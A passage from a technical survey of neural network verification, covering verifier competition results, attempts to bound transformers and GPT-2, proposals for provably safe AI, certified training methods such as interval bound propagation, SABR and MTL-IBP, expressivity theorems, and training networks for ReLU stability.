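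Even a proof that covers every input pixel of a large network may mean little if the perturbation budget ε is tiny. For nearly any input to a ReLU network, a small enough ε leaves no unstable neurons, which makes the proof easy. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, includes camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the benchmark's 100 instances.

α,β-CROWN failed on 77 of 200 vision transformer instances, even though these networks have nearly two thousand times fewer parameters than VGG-16. A transformer is a network built around attention, which computes how strongly each part of the input should influence every other part. Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input and then applies softmax, a function that turns scores into proportions. A ReLU neuron becomes exactly linear once the verifier fixes it on or off, but a product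 of two varying quantities stays nonlinear however often the verifier splits the problem, so its bounds tighten only gradually.

The transformers in this benchmark had already been made easier to verify. They have two or three layers and three attention heads, and use a simpler normalisation step than usual. The two networks classify only about 60% and 62% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the perturbation budget is ε = 1/255. However, the benchmark is harder because it excludes images that basic linear bounds could verify and those on which an attack succeeded, so the solve rate of 61.5% is not a certified accuracy.

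The verifier ACT reported a proof for all 200 transformer instances, in about a second each, and won this benchmark. The competition's rules accept a claimed proof unless another verifier produces a valid counterexample, and the benchmark's proposers had removed the images with known counterexamples. The proposers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The organisers also penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. Its 200 claimed proofs are therefore weak evidence that small transformers are easy to verify.

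α,β-CROWN left 209 instances in the regular track without a correct verdict. Five groups of image classifiers account for 190 of them: the vision transformers (77), the CIFAR-100 networks (40), the CORA benchmark's networks, which come from three training methods (28), the TinyImageNet network (23), and networks from recent certified training (22). In all five, thousands of inputs may change at once in most or all instances. On everything else, α,β-CROWN failed on 19 of 2,533 instances. Nine of those 19 concern traffic-sign classifiers whose neurons output only −1 or 1. For these classifiers the verifiers found counterexamples, but none of them produced a single proof.

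Networks with few inputs can be verified against stronger properties than local robustness. In the cersyve benchmark, networks with up to 4,000 parameters certify the safety of a control system, and the properties must hold for every state in a bounded region. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances. It also solved 68 of 69 instances for networks that predict the settings of an electrical power system, where the properties limit voltages, generator output and the flow on each line.

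These proofs also may not hold for the software that runs, because many verifiers treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, while computers round after almost every operation. Ladner and colleagues note that a counterexample very close to the decision boundary can therefore be valid in one program and invalid in another. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) addresses this by stating properties about the C code that implements a network. Its test set contains 912 verification problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

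### Language models

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must, in the worst case, try every sequence in the set it is checking. A proof is feasible only if the verifier can use a compact description of that set, such as a logical constraint or a regular language (the set of strings that match a certain kind of search pattern).

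Images don't have this problem because a box of pixel values is already a compact description. Researchers who work with text often get a similar box from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words or sentences. In the safeNLP benchmark, a language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence into an embedding, and a small network sorts the embeddings into two classes. In one dataset, the small network has to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine; the other dataset consists of medical questions. Each box is the smallest one that contains the embeddings of a sentence's variants, which have typing errors, changed words or new phrasing. The property to verify is that the small network gives every point in the box the right class.

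Such a proof covers only the small network, not Sentence-BERT, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The box also contains many points that no sentence produces, so a counterexample may not correspond to any text. Of the 1,080 instances, 662 have a counterexample and 418 have a proof.

More recently, researchers have tried to analyse the internals of language models. In several of these attempts, they describe sets of values as zonotopes. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) defines a zonotope as the set of all points that can be reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a number from −1 to 1. With the centre (1, 2) and one generator (1, 1), the zonotope is the line segment from (0, 1) to (2, 3), on which both coordinates rise together. A separate range for each coordinate would lose that connection and describe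 a full square.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a more general kind of zonotope to the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to determine what the parts of a network compute, usually from individual inputs. The aim here is to prove that such findings hold for every input in a small neighbourhood. The full representation would need about 590,000 generators for each attention score, so the method computes bounds directly from the score's formula, which takes about a second per sample.

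In GPT-2's second layer, with ε = 0.001, the method certified 230 of 480 queries. Each query concerns one attention head at one position in one of five samples. CROWN, the linear bound method on which α,β-CROWN builds, certified only one of the 480. CROWN did better than interval bounds on small models but worse on GPT-2, so results on small transformers don't reliably predict results on larger ones.

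*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA, a verifier based on ordinary zonotopes, to language models. For each layer, CORA computes a zonotope that contains every possible output. This zonotope is exact for a linear layer. For a nonlinear function, CORA uses a linear approximation and adds an interval wide enough to cover the error, so the final set may be too large to prove a true property. In September 2026, Duong, Le and Nguyen, who work on NeuralSAT, published another proposal, *ZonoGPT*, aimed at large GPT models.

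These results apply to real language models, but proving a bound on the attention in one layer doesn't prove anything about the text that the model writes. To prove something about the text, the bounds would have to stay tight through all twelve layers of GPT-2 and then through each generated token, since each token becomes part of the next input. GPT-2 is also small compared with GPT-3, from 2020, which has 175 billion parameters, about 1,400 times as many.

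### Proofs of average performance

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proves a lower bound on a model's average accuracy over a set of inputs, which is a weaker guarantee than local robustness. The models are small transformers trained to output the largest of K numbers, a task called Max-of-K.

The most direct proof runs the model on every input and counts the correct answers. For inputs of K = 4 numbers, each with 64 possible values, this takes about 16.8 million runs, and each further number in the input multiplies the runs by 64. An explanation of how the model works can shorten the proof. Suppose the attention head attends more strongly to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. The proof can then check how much more strongly the head attends to larger numbers and how reliably it copies, and combine the two results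 without running every sequence.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme. A verifier program receives the model's weights and an explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound must be valid even if the explanation is bad. A better explanation gives a tighter bound or a shorter computation, so researchers can also use the method to grade explanations.

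Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding a model shortens the proofs. But their models have a single attention layer and lack the other layers and the normalisation of an ordinary transformer. They could do little to shorten the part of the proof about what the attention head copies to the output.

Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as the accumulation of "structureless" errors. An explanation accounts for most of each weight matrix and leaves a remainder that looks like noise. These remainders may largely cancel in practice, but a proof has to use the worst case for each one, and the worst cases add up through the model. The same thing happens in bound propagation, where every layer adds some slack to the bounds of the layer before. One remedy they suggest is to replace worst-case bounds with heuristic estimates for the typical case, which might scale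 better but would no longer give a proof.

### Proposals that need proofs about advanced AI

Some researchers want to base the safety of far more capable systems on mathematical guarantees. The best-known proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a specified harm stays below some limit.

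This requires much more than the competition does, because the guarantee covers the consequences of a system's actions over time. It also depends on a world model that nobody can prove correct. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols and that people lack models of the physical world precise enough to extend a proof to it.

Another objection is that people often cannot write down the property they want. Nobody has a formula for "causes no harm" or "gives good medical advice". Even in image classification, researchers want the output to stay the same whenever a person would still see the same object, but they verify a box of pixel values because they can define one. The box leaves out changes such as a slight rotation of the image, which may change many pixels a lot.

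Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a specification can cover a single task or a limited list of serious harms, rather than everything people value. They add that it can err on the side of caution and that AI systems could help people draft and test it. The competition's benchmarks partly support this reply. Engineers can state exactly which voltages a power system tolerates and which advisories an aircraft must not receive, and verifiers have proved such properties for small networks. The medical part of safeNLP has no comparable definition of a harmful answer, so its property is about boxes around example sentences. The reply therefore works for engineered systems with measurable limits, but much less well for a general assistant that answers in free text.

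Even when a specification exists, it can be hard in practice to state it about a real network. Daggitt (2026) considers the obvious approach of writing both the network and the property in an interactive theorem prover, a program for building proofs that a computer checks. Just writing the network down may crash the prover, because even networks considered small can have tens of millions of parameters. The prover would also need a definition of each type of operation the network uses, and PyTorch, a common library for building networks, has more than 3,500 types.

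Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed that AI systems should write programs together with proofs that the programs meet their specifications. Finding such a proof may be very hard, but a short, trusted program can check it. If people run only the programs whose proofs pass the check, they can have a guarantee about those programs without verifying the large network that wrote them. This makes verification easier because the program, unlike an ordinary trained network, is written with a proof in mind.

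## Training networks against computed bounds, from 2018

Ordinary training isn't designed to make a network easy to bound. It adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training examples and doesn't depend on its outputs for nearby inputs. Certified training instead computes bounds on the outputs over all allowed inputs for each training example, and minimises the loss at the worst outputs that the bounds permit.

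### The loss at the worst bound

Classifiers are usually trained to minimise the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. Suppose a network scores the correct class 3 and the only other class 2. The loss is log(1 + e^(2−3)), or about 0.31. If the bounds for a given budget put the correct score at 2 or more and the other at 3 or less, the worst-case loss under those bounds is log(1 + e^(3−2)), or about 1.31. Certified training uses gradient descent to lower this worst-case loss.

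No allowed input need produce both extremes at once, so 1.31 may overstate the true worst case. Adversarial training errs in the other direction. It attacks each training example and minimises the loss at the input that the attack finds, although a worse input may exist. For every example, therefore,

loss under attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss at the computed bounds.

If the loss at the bounds, on the right, is below log 2 (about 0.69), the network is guaranteed to be robust at that example, because the lowest possible score for the correct class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class. A small value on the left doesn't guarantee robustness.

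### Interval bound propagation as a training signal

The cheapest bounds are intervals. Let the inputs to a layer lie in intervals with centres c and half-widths r. If the layer computes Wx + b, its outputs lie in intervals with

c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU then turns each interval from c′ − r′ to c′ + r′ into one from max(0, c′ − r′) to max(0, c′ + r′). At the first layer, c is the training example and every entry of r is ε. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network two or three times.

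A small example shows how training can reduce the looseness of intervals. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), for x between 0 and 1.

Both neurons are on throughout this range, so f(x) = (x + 1) − x = 1. But interval propagation gives [1, 2] for the first neuron and [0, 1] for the second. The smallest difference between these intervals is 1 − 1 = 0 and the largest is 2 − 0 = 2, so the output interval is [0, 2].

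If both neurons multiply x by an adjustable weight w ≥ 0, the function becomes ReLU(wx + 1) − ReLU(wx). It still equals 1 everywhere on the range, but interval propagation now gives it the interval [1 − w, 1 + w]. For example, the output exceeds 0.5 for every w, but interval propagation can prove this only when w is below 0.5. Training against the bound therefore lowers w, which tightens the bound without changing the outputs.

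Lowering w does no harm in this example. In a real classifier, however, the same weights also carry the information that separates the classes, and the bounds get looser with depth. Suppose each neuron adds up 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, assigned at random. Positive and negative terms largely cancel, so typical values stay about the same size from layer to layer. The half-widths don't cancel, because the formula uses absolute values, so each layer multiplies them by 10. Once the intervals are wide, a ReLU cuts off roughly the negative half, so the half-widths grow by a factor of about 5 per layer, or more than 15,000 after six layers. To get useful bounds, training has to make the weights much smaller or sparser than accuracy alone would require. This limits what the network can compute, which is the main reason certified training reduces accuracy.

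### The first methods

In 2018, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter published one of the first methods that worked for networks with several layers. They bounded each unstable neuron with the two lines described earlier for α,β-CROWN, but fixed the lower line's slope to match the upper one's. Their best-known result was a network for classifying the handwritten digits in MNIST, with a proof that changing each pixel by up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1) could not raise its test error above 5.8%. A Stanford group's method, based on semidefinite programming, handled only networks with one hidden layer.

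In the same year, Matthew Mirman, Timon Gehr and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich presented DiffAI, which applies abstract interpretation to neural networks. This technique from program analysis computes a set that contains every value a program can produce. DiffAI makes each step of the computation differentiable so that training can use the result. The set can be a box of intervals or a more precise shape that combines intervals with a zonotope.

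Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues (2018), in *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers*, objected that earlier methods still had to solve an optimisation problem for every training example. Their alternative, predictor-verifier training, uses a second network to guess the solution. The function f shows what it has to guess. Write f as a − b, where a = ReLU(x + 1) and b = ReLU(x). A verifier can treat a and b as free values within their intervals if it adds a penalty for breaking the equations that define them:

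a − b + λ₁(ReLU(x + 1) − a) + λ₂(ReLU(x) − b).

For values that the network produces, both brackets are zero. The maximum of this expression is therefore an upper bound on f for any choice of the multipliers λ₁ and λ₂. With both multipliers at 0, the maximum is 2, the same as the interval bound. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = −1, a and b cancel, leaving (x + 1) − x = 1, so the bound is exact.

In predictor-verifier training, the second network takes the first network's neuron values and the correct label, and outputs the multipliers used to compute the bound. Poor multipliers make the bound looser but never wrong, so nobody has to verify the second network. Both networks train together on a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and a term that grows with the bound. Dvijotham and colleagues reported better certified accuracy than earlier methods on MNIST and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and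 the first non-trivial certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that they knew of.

Later in 2018, Sven Gowal and most of the same researchers at DeepMind removed the second network and trained on interval bounds alone. This worked better than almost anyone expected, but only with a gradual start. An untrained network has such wide intervals that the loss gives little useful direction. As Kaulen and colleagues describe it, the method minimises

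κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the interval bounds),

and lowers κ from 1 to 0 while it raises the training budget from zero to its final value over hundreds of passes through the data.

Most later work refined this recipe. CROWN-IBP (2020) used intervals inside the network and linear bounds for the final layer, then gradually switched to intervals alone during training. Another 2020 method needed less computation to calculate its loss on datasets with many classes. In 2021 Shi and colleagues made the gradual start much shorter by choosing better initial weights, adding a term that discourages wide intervals, and using a layer that rescales the values of neurons during training.

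### Losses between the attack and the bound

Interval-trained networks are easy to bound, but their training loss overestimates the worst-case loss, while adversarial training underestimates it. Since 2023, the leading methods have aimed for an estimate between the two.

SABR, which Mark Müller and colleagues published in 2023, applies interval propagation to a small box instead of the full set of allowed inputs. An attack first finds a harmful input, and SABR centres the box near it, inside the allowed set. The box's width is a fraction τ of the full set's width. For f, a box from 0.5 to 1 gives [1.5, 2] for the first neuron and [0.5, 1] for the second, so the output interval is [0.5, 1.5], half as wide as before. SABR can also multiply the intervals by a constant below 1 before each ReLU, which narrows them further.

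MTL-IBP, which Alessandro De Palma and colleagues published in 2024, mixes the two losses directly:

α · (loss at the interval bounds) + (1 − α) · (loss under attack).

The mixed loss is α times the loss at the bounds plus 1 − α times the loss under attack, so α = 1 gives interval training and α = 0 gives adversarial training. If the loss is 0.5 under attack and 1.31 at the bounds, α = 0.1 gives a mixed loss of 0.58, so the bounds still influence the network's weights but don't dominate them.

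Neither loss is an upper bound on the worst case, because SABR ignores most of the allowed inputs and MTL-IBP gives most of the weight to an attack that may fail. A low training loss therefore no longer proves robustness, and a verifier has to check the finished network from scratch. For an interval-trained network, one pass of the training bounds proves robustness on many inputs, whereas researchers use complete verifiers with branch and bound to measure what SABR and MTL-IBP achieve. The newer methods are more accurate, but verifying their networks takes more computation.

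### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds often lowers accuracy. Researchers call this the paradox of certified training, because tighter bounds should raise accuracy if looseness is what lowers it. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five kinds of bound and measured certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness separately, on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against ε.

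| Bound used in training | Tightness (higher is tighter) | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals for unstable neurons only) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP without the return to intervals | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ (equivalent to Wong and Kolter's bounds) | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The loosest bound trained the best network, by more than 16 percentage points over the tightest.

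The fault must lie in the search for good weights. hBox is provably tighter than interval propagation on every network, so with the same weights it certifies every example that intervals certify. The best weights for hBox must therefore be at least as good as the best weights for intervals. Yet training with hBox ended at 83.7%, against 86.8% for intervals, so gradient descent did not reach the better weights available.

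Jovanović and colleagues identify two causes. The first is discontinuity, which a small calculation with hBox illustrates. Suppose z lies between l and 1, and we want an upper bound on ReLU(z) − z. If l = −0.01, the neuron is unstable, so hBox replaces ReLU(z) with the interval [0, 1] and gets a bound of 1 + 0.01 = 1.01. If l = 0, the neuron is always on, so hBox uses ReLU(z) = z and gets a bound of 0. Raising l by 0.01 therefore lowers the bound by 1.01, but the gradient at l = −0.01 predicts a fall of only 0.01. Training gets no signal that a much better bound is so close, and it may just as easily cross such a jump in the wrong direction. Intervals give a poor bound in both cases, 1.01 and then 1, but it changes smoothly with l.

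CROWN has similar jumps because it switches between two lower lines for each unstable neuron. When l = −1 and u rises past 1, the line changes from 0 to z, so the neuron's lower bound drops from 0 to −1.

The second cause is sensitivity. In tighter methods, the bound for one layer depends in a complicated way on the weights of all earlier layers, so the gradient is a good guide only for very small steps. Jovanović and colleagues give this explanation for DeepZ, whose bounds have no jumps. They also tried to fix the tighter methods by changing how those methods bound unstable neurons, but a change that improved one property often made another worse.

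The success of SABR and MTL-IBP supports the explanation that tighter bounds make the training loss harder to optimise, rather than the suggestion that they constrain the weights too strongly. Both methods make the training loss less loose using intervals, which keep the bounds continuous. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the optimisation problem more directly by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights. This smooths out jumps and small dips, so training can use tighter bounds.

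### What bounded networks can express

No training method can produce a network that is both accurate and easy to bound unless such a network exists. Several theorems address whether one does, and they seem to conflict because some concern approximate bounds and others concern exact ones.

In 2020, Maximilian Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for any continuous function on a bounded, closed region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network for which interval propagation gives lower and upper bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. Intervals are therefore good enough, in principle, for any classifier that leaves a little room between its classes. The theorem sets no useful limit on the size of the network and gives no reason to expect that training would find it.

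The negative theorems show that the tolerance cannot always be zero. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021), by Mirman, Baader and Vechev, proves two. The first is that, for some datasets of just three points on a line, no ReLU network can classify the points in a way that lets intervals prove every robustness property that is true of the network, right up to its decision boundary. A network can avoid this limit by having a wider margin than the property requires, so the theorem doesn't contradict the positive one. The second theorem doesn't require intervals to prove every true property, but it applies only to networks with one hidden layer. No such network can classify certain simple datasets in a way that intervals can prove robust, although one hidden layer is enough to approximate any continuous function when no proof is required.

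The neurons in the two-neuron network described earlier add up to the absolute value of x, and intervals overestimate that sum. For some convex functions of one variable made of straight pieces, no network that computes the function has exact interval bounds.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, asked whether tighter bounds remove this obstacle. With one input variable, tighter methods allow networks with exact bounds to express more functions, and there can be exponentially more such networks for the same function. With two or more input variables, some functions that are convex, increasing and made of flat pieces cannot be computed by any ReLU network with exact bounds, even using the tightest method that treats each neuron separately.

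The maximum of two numbers is a function of this type. For x and y between 0 and 1, one can write it as

max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

Since z = x − y lies between −1 and 1, the best upper line for the ReLU is z/2 + 1/2. The bound on max(x, y) is then y + (x − y)/2 + 1/2 = (x + y)/2 + 1/2, which reaches 1.5 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1.

A verifier can get tighter bounds by bounding neurons jointly. With r = ReLU(x − y) and s = ReLU(y), the inequality r + s ≤ 1 holds for all allowed inputs and gives the exact answer. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) proved in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that joint bounds of this kind are also inexact for some ReLU networks, a limit they call a universal convex barrier.

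They also found two ways around it. One is to add a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network, which makes joint bounds exact. Methods that bound each neuron separately can't be made exact this way. The other is to split the input set into convex pieces and bound each one, which takes fewer pieces with joint bounds than with separate ones. Neither result makes verification fast in general, because exact verification is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, either designing the extra neurons or computing the joint bounds must sometimes take more than polynomial time.

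These theorems do not show that interval bounds limit accuracy today. A classifier needs only the right sign for the margin between its classes, and the 2020 theorem shows that intervals can provide it. The paradox also suggests that training becomes the limit before expressiveness does, since tighter bounds can express more yet train worse. Some evidence does suggest that interval bounds limit accuracy. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Kaulen and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that interval training, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP all reach about the same certified accuracy. That shared limit might come from interval bounds, which all four methods use, but it might equally come from their shared network architecture or the difficulty of the task.

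### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

Two recent projects tried to measure how good these methods are. CTBench, which Yuhao Mao, Stefan Balauca and Vechev published in 2025, implemented them in one library and tuned each with up to 250 training runs per benchmark. When tuned with equal care, the older methods performed better than they had in their original publications. But CTBench tuned only for certified accuracy, which greatly reduced standard accuracy on some benchmarks.

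Kaulen and colleagues therefore looked for each method's Pareto front, the set of results where neither standard nor certified accuracy can rise without the other falling. They ran an automated search using CTRAIN, a library that Kaulen and Holger Hoos had released in 2025, with 300 training runs per method and benchmark. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR had the highest standard accuracy, and MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy by a small margin. CROWN-IBP, a method from 2020, reached a standard accuracy nearly 6 percentage points above its best published result. Much of the improvement came from settings that later researchers had dropped as unnecessary, such as the gradual change from the ordinary loss to the bound.

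At ε = 8/255, plain interval training was among the best methods for achieving higher standard accuracy, so progress at this perturbation size has been slight over eight years. Progress at smaller sizes is real, and for standard accuracy it is larger than earlier comparisons had shown.

Published figures are also somewhat too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings by performance on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, every front they obtained was worse. Certified robustness also varies with the random numbers used in training, which is the subject of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). A lead of one percentage point from a single network is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

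The 2026 competition for network verifiers included the benchmark Challenging Certified Training, which Kaulen built from six networks trained with MTL-IBP. CNN-7 is the standard seven-layer convolutional architecture in this field, and the wide version has more neurons per layer. TinyImageNet consists of small photographs in 200 classes. Ladner and colleagues report results for α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

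| Data and budget | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

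Ordinary training does far better on unperturbed images. Kaiming He and colleagues reported about 93.6% on CIFAR-10 for a residual network in 2015. The best standard accuracy in the table is about 8 points lower at ε = 2/255 and about 36 points lower at ε = 8/255. Some of that gap comes from He's network being much deeper and having a different design. But the drop of more than 26 points between the two values of ε, with the same architecture and data, comes from requiring robustness to larger perturbations. Even at the smaller ε, about a third of the test images have no guarantee.

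The first two rows also show that timeouts can leave researchers unable to tell which of two networks is more robust. The wide network's certified accuracy is almost 6 points below the standard one's, but it has more than twice as many timeouts. If every timeout were a robust input, the wide network would be robust on 74.61% of the images and the standard one on 72.62%. Each network's true share lies between this figure and its certified accuracy, and the two ranges overlap. In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs reached the time limit, and these used about 830 hours.

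For the competition, Kaulen selected ten images per network: two that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that had taken it 10 to 100 seconds, three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three on which it had timed out. Together, the entrants solved 39 of these 60 instances, with 27 proofs and 12 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN solved 38 and Vibecheck 33. α,β-CROWN had timed out on only 18 of the 60 beforehand, so it had previously settled at least three of the 21 instances left unsolved. This is probably because the competition caps each benchmark at six hours, an average of six minutes per instance.

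SuperSimple, the baseline that uses linear bounds without branch and bound, found 11 of the 12 counterexamples but none of the 27 proofs. Kaulen chose the instances to include many hard ones, so the result is weak evidence about the average test image. But even with the best current certified training, bounds that are quick to compute still fail on some robust inputs.

Researchers are still looking for better ways to combine attacks and bounds. Two papers from 2026, De Palma's and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is adversarially trained to resist attacks, and the student is the network to be certified.

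## Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons, from 2019

Certified training tightens the bounds on a network's outputs, while other methods aim to reduce the number of unstable neurons. Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases a complete verifier must check, so stabilising ten of them divides the maximum number of cases by about a thousand. Unstable neurons also loosen the bounds the verifier uses to settle each branch.

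### How a neuron becomes stable

A neuron with weights (1, −2), bias 0.5 and input (0.3, 0.1) has a weighted sum of 0.3 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. If each input can change by up to ε, the sum can change by up to (1 + 2)ε = 3ε. At ε = 0.1, the sum ranges from 0.3 to 0.9, so the neuron is always on and a verifier can treat it as a linear function. At ε = 0.3, the sum ranges from −0.3 to 1.5, and the verifier may have to consider "on" and "off" separately.

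Training could stabilise this neuron at ε = 0.3 by moving the sum away from zero. With a bias of 0.9, for example, the sum ranges from 0.1 to 1.9. Training could also make the weights smaller or set some of them to zero. With weights (1, 0), the sum ranges from 0.5 to 1.1. Either change alters what the neuron computes. A neuron that is on for every input does only what a linear layer could do, so too much stability reduces the network's accuracy.

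### Training for an exact verifier

In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), which appeared at a conference in 2019, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues chose a complete verifier and then trained networks to suit it. The verifier turns each problem into a mixed-integer program, which has linear constraints and some variables that can only be 0 or 1. Only unstable neurons need such a variable, one each.

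Their main tool is an extra term in the training loss. Let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's weighted sum. The neuron is stable when l and u have the same sign, but a loss that only checks signs has no useful gradient. Xiao and colleagues therefore add up a smooth substitute over all neurons:

−tanh(1 + u · l).

For the neuron above, u · l is 0.27 at ε = 0.1 and the term is −0.85. At ε = 0.3, u · l is −0.45 and the term rises to −0.50. For a neuron that ranges from −2 to 2, the term is close to its maximum of 1 and almost flat, so the loss mainly affects neurons that are fairly close to stable.

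The bounds l and u come from interval propagation, which can label a stable neuron as unstable but never the reverse. To reduce these false labels, Xiao and colleagues refined the intervals so that terms passing through neurons that are always on can cancel. In the third layer of one MNIST network, the verifier found an average of 32 unstable neurons per image, compared with 43 using the refined intervals and 70 using plain intervals.

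They combined this loss with adversarial training and three simpler steps. One penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights towards zero. Another, weight pruning, sets weights smaller than 0.001 to zero. The third, neuron pruning, turns a neuron into a constant zero if it is on for fewer than 10% of the training images, and makes it linear if it is off for fewer than 10%. The table shows the effect of adding these steps one at a time for MNIST at ε = 0.1.

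| Training | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons per image | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| + penalty on weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
| + neuron pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| + stability loss | 98.68% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

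The first row covers 100 images with a time limit of an hour per image, and the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of two minutes per image. Most of the gain comes from the penalty on weights, a standard technique not designed for verification. The penalty makes the program smaller and narrows each neuron's range, which grows with the sum of the absolute weights.

The stability loss then makes solving 13 times faster and lowers standard accuracy by 0.26 percentage points. On MNIST at ε = 0.2 and 0.3, solving is about 8 and 4 times faster, respectively, and accuracy also falls by less than half a point. A heavier weight on the loss makes solving 65 times faster but lowers accuracy by one point.

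These speed-ups exclude the time the verifier takes to set up the program, which is mostly spent computing bounds for every neuron. At ε = 0.1, setup took an average of 9.6 seconds without the stability loss and 5.0 seconds with it. Total time per image fell from 16.0 to 5.5 seconds, a factor of about 3 rather than 13. Across the five combinations of dataset and budget that Xiao and colleagues tested, total time fell by factors of 1.3 to 3.

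### Easier to verify without being more robust

The stability loss reduced accuracy much more on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, it lowered standard accuracy from 50.69% to 40.45% and accuracy under attack from 31.28% to 26.78%, but raised certified accuracy from 7.09% to 20.27%. Certified accuracy rose because the verifier finished on many more images within two minutes, though the network may well have become less robust.

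In four of the five settings, Xiao and colleagues list a certified-training method that already had higher certified accuracy than theirs. On CIFAR-10, for instance, DiffAI reached a certified accuracy of 35.2% and a standard accuracy of 54.2%, although on only 500 images and with a budget slightly below 8/255.

Xiao and colleagues still had a good argument for using a complete verifier: given enough time, it can determine whether a network is robust on an input, however the network was trained. The certified-training methods of 2018 each computed bounds in their own way, and those bounds often failed on networks trained any other way. When the Stanford group that used semidefinite programming applied its bounds to a network trained by Wong and Kolter's method, it could prove robustness for less than 10% of inputs.

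The experiments also showed that the number of unstable neurons is an imperfect predictor of verification time. Some problems took a long time despite having few unstable neurons, and Xiao and colleagues left the reason as an open question. Larger networks also remained hard to verify. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a six-layer network resisted attack slightly better than a three-layer one (93.25% against 92.05%), but its certified accuracy was only 59.60%, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. It averaged 251 unstable neurons per image, compared with about 100 for the smaller network.

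### Making a trained network sparser

Pruning can also start from a finished network. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, take a trained network and look for sparser weights that preserve its behaviour on a set of validation inputs. VNN stands for "verification-friendly neural network". The method works through the layers in order, and for each layer it minimises the sum of the absolute values of the weights and biases under three conditions:

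- each neuron in the layer keeps nearly the same output on every validation input;
- every neuron in that layer and later ones stays on or off as before;
- the network still assigns each validation input to its correct class, if desired by a set margin.

The second condition makes the problem tractable because it fixes which neurons are on and which are off. Every later layer is then a linear function of the weights being adjusted, so the whole search is a linear program.

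This differs from ordinary pruning by size, which removes small weights without checking how that affects the classifications. Baninajjar and colleagues report that, with their method, verifiers could prove robustness for up to 46 times as many MNIST images as after pruning by size, and up to 76 times as many as for the original network. For networks that detect epileptic seizures and irregular heartbeats, the gains over the original networks were up to 24 and 34 times, respectively.

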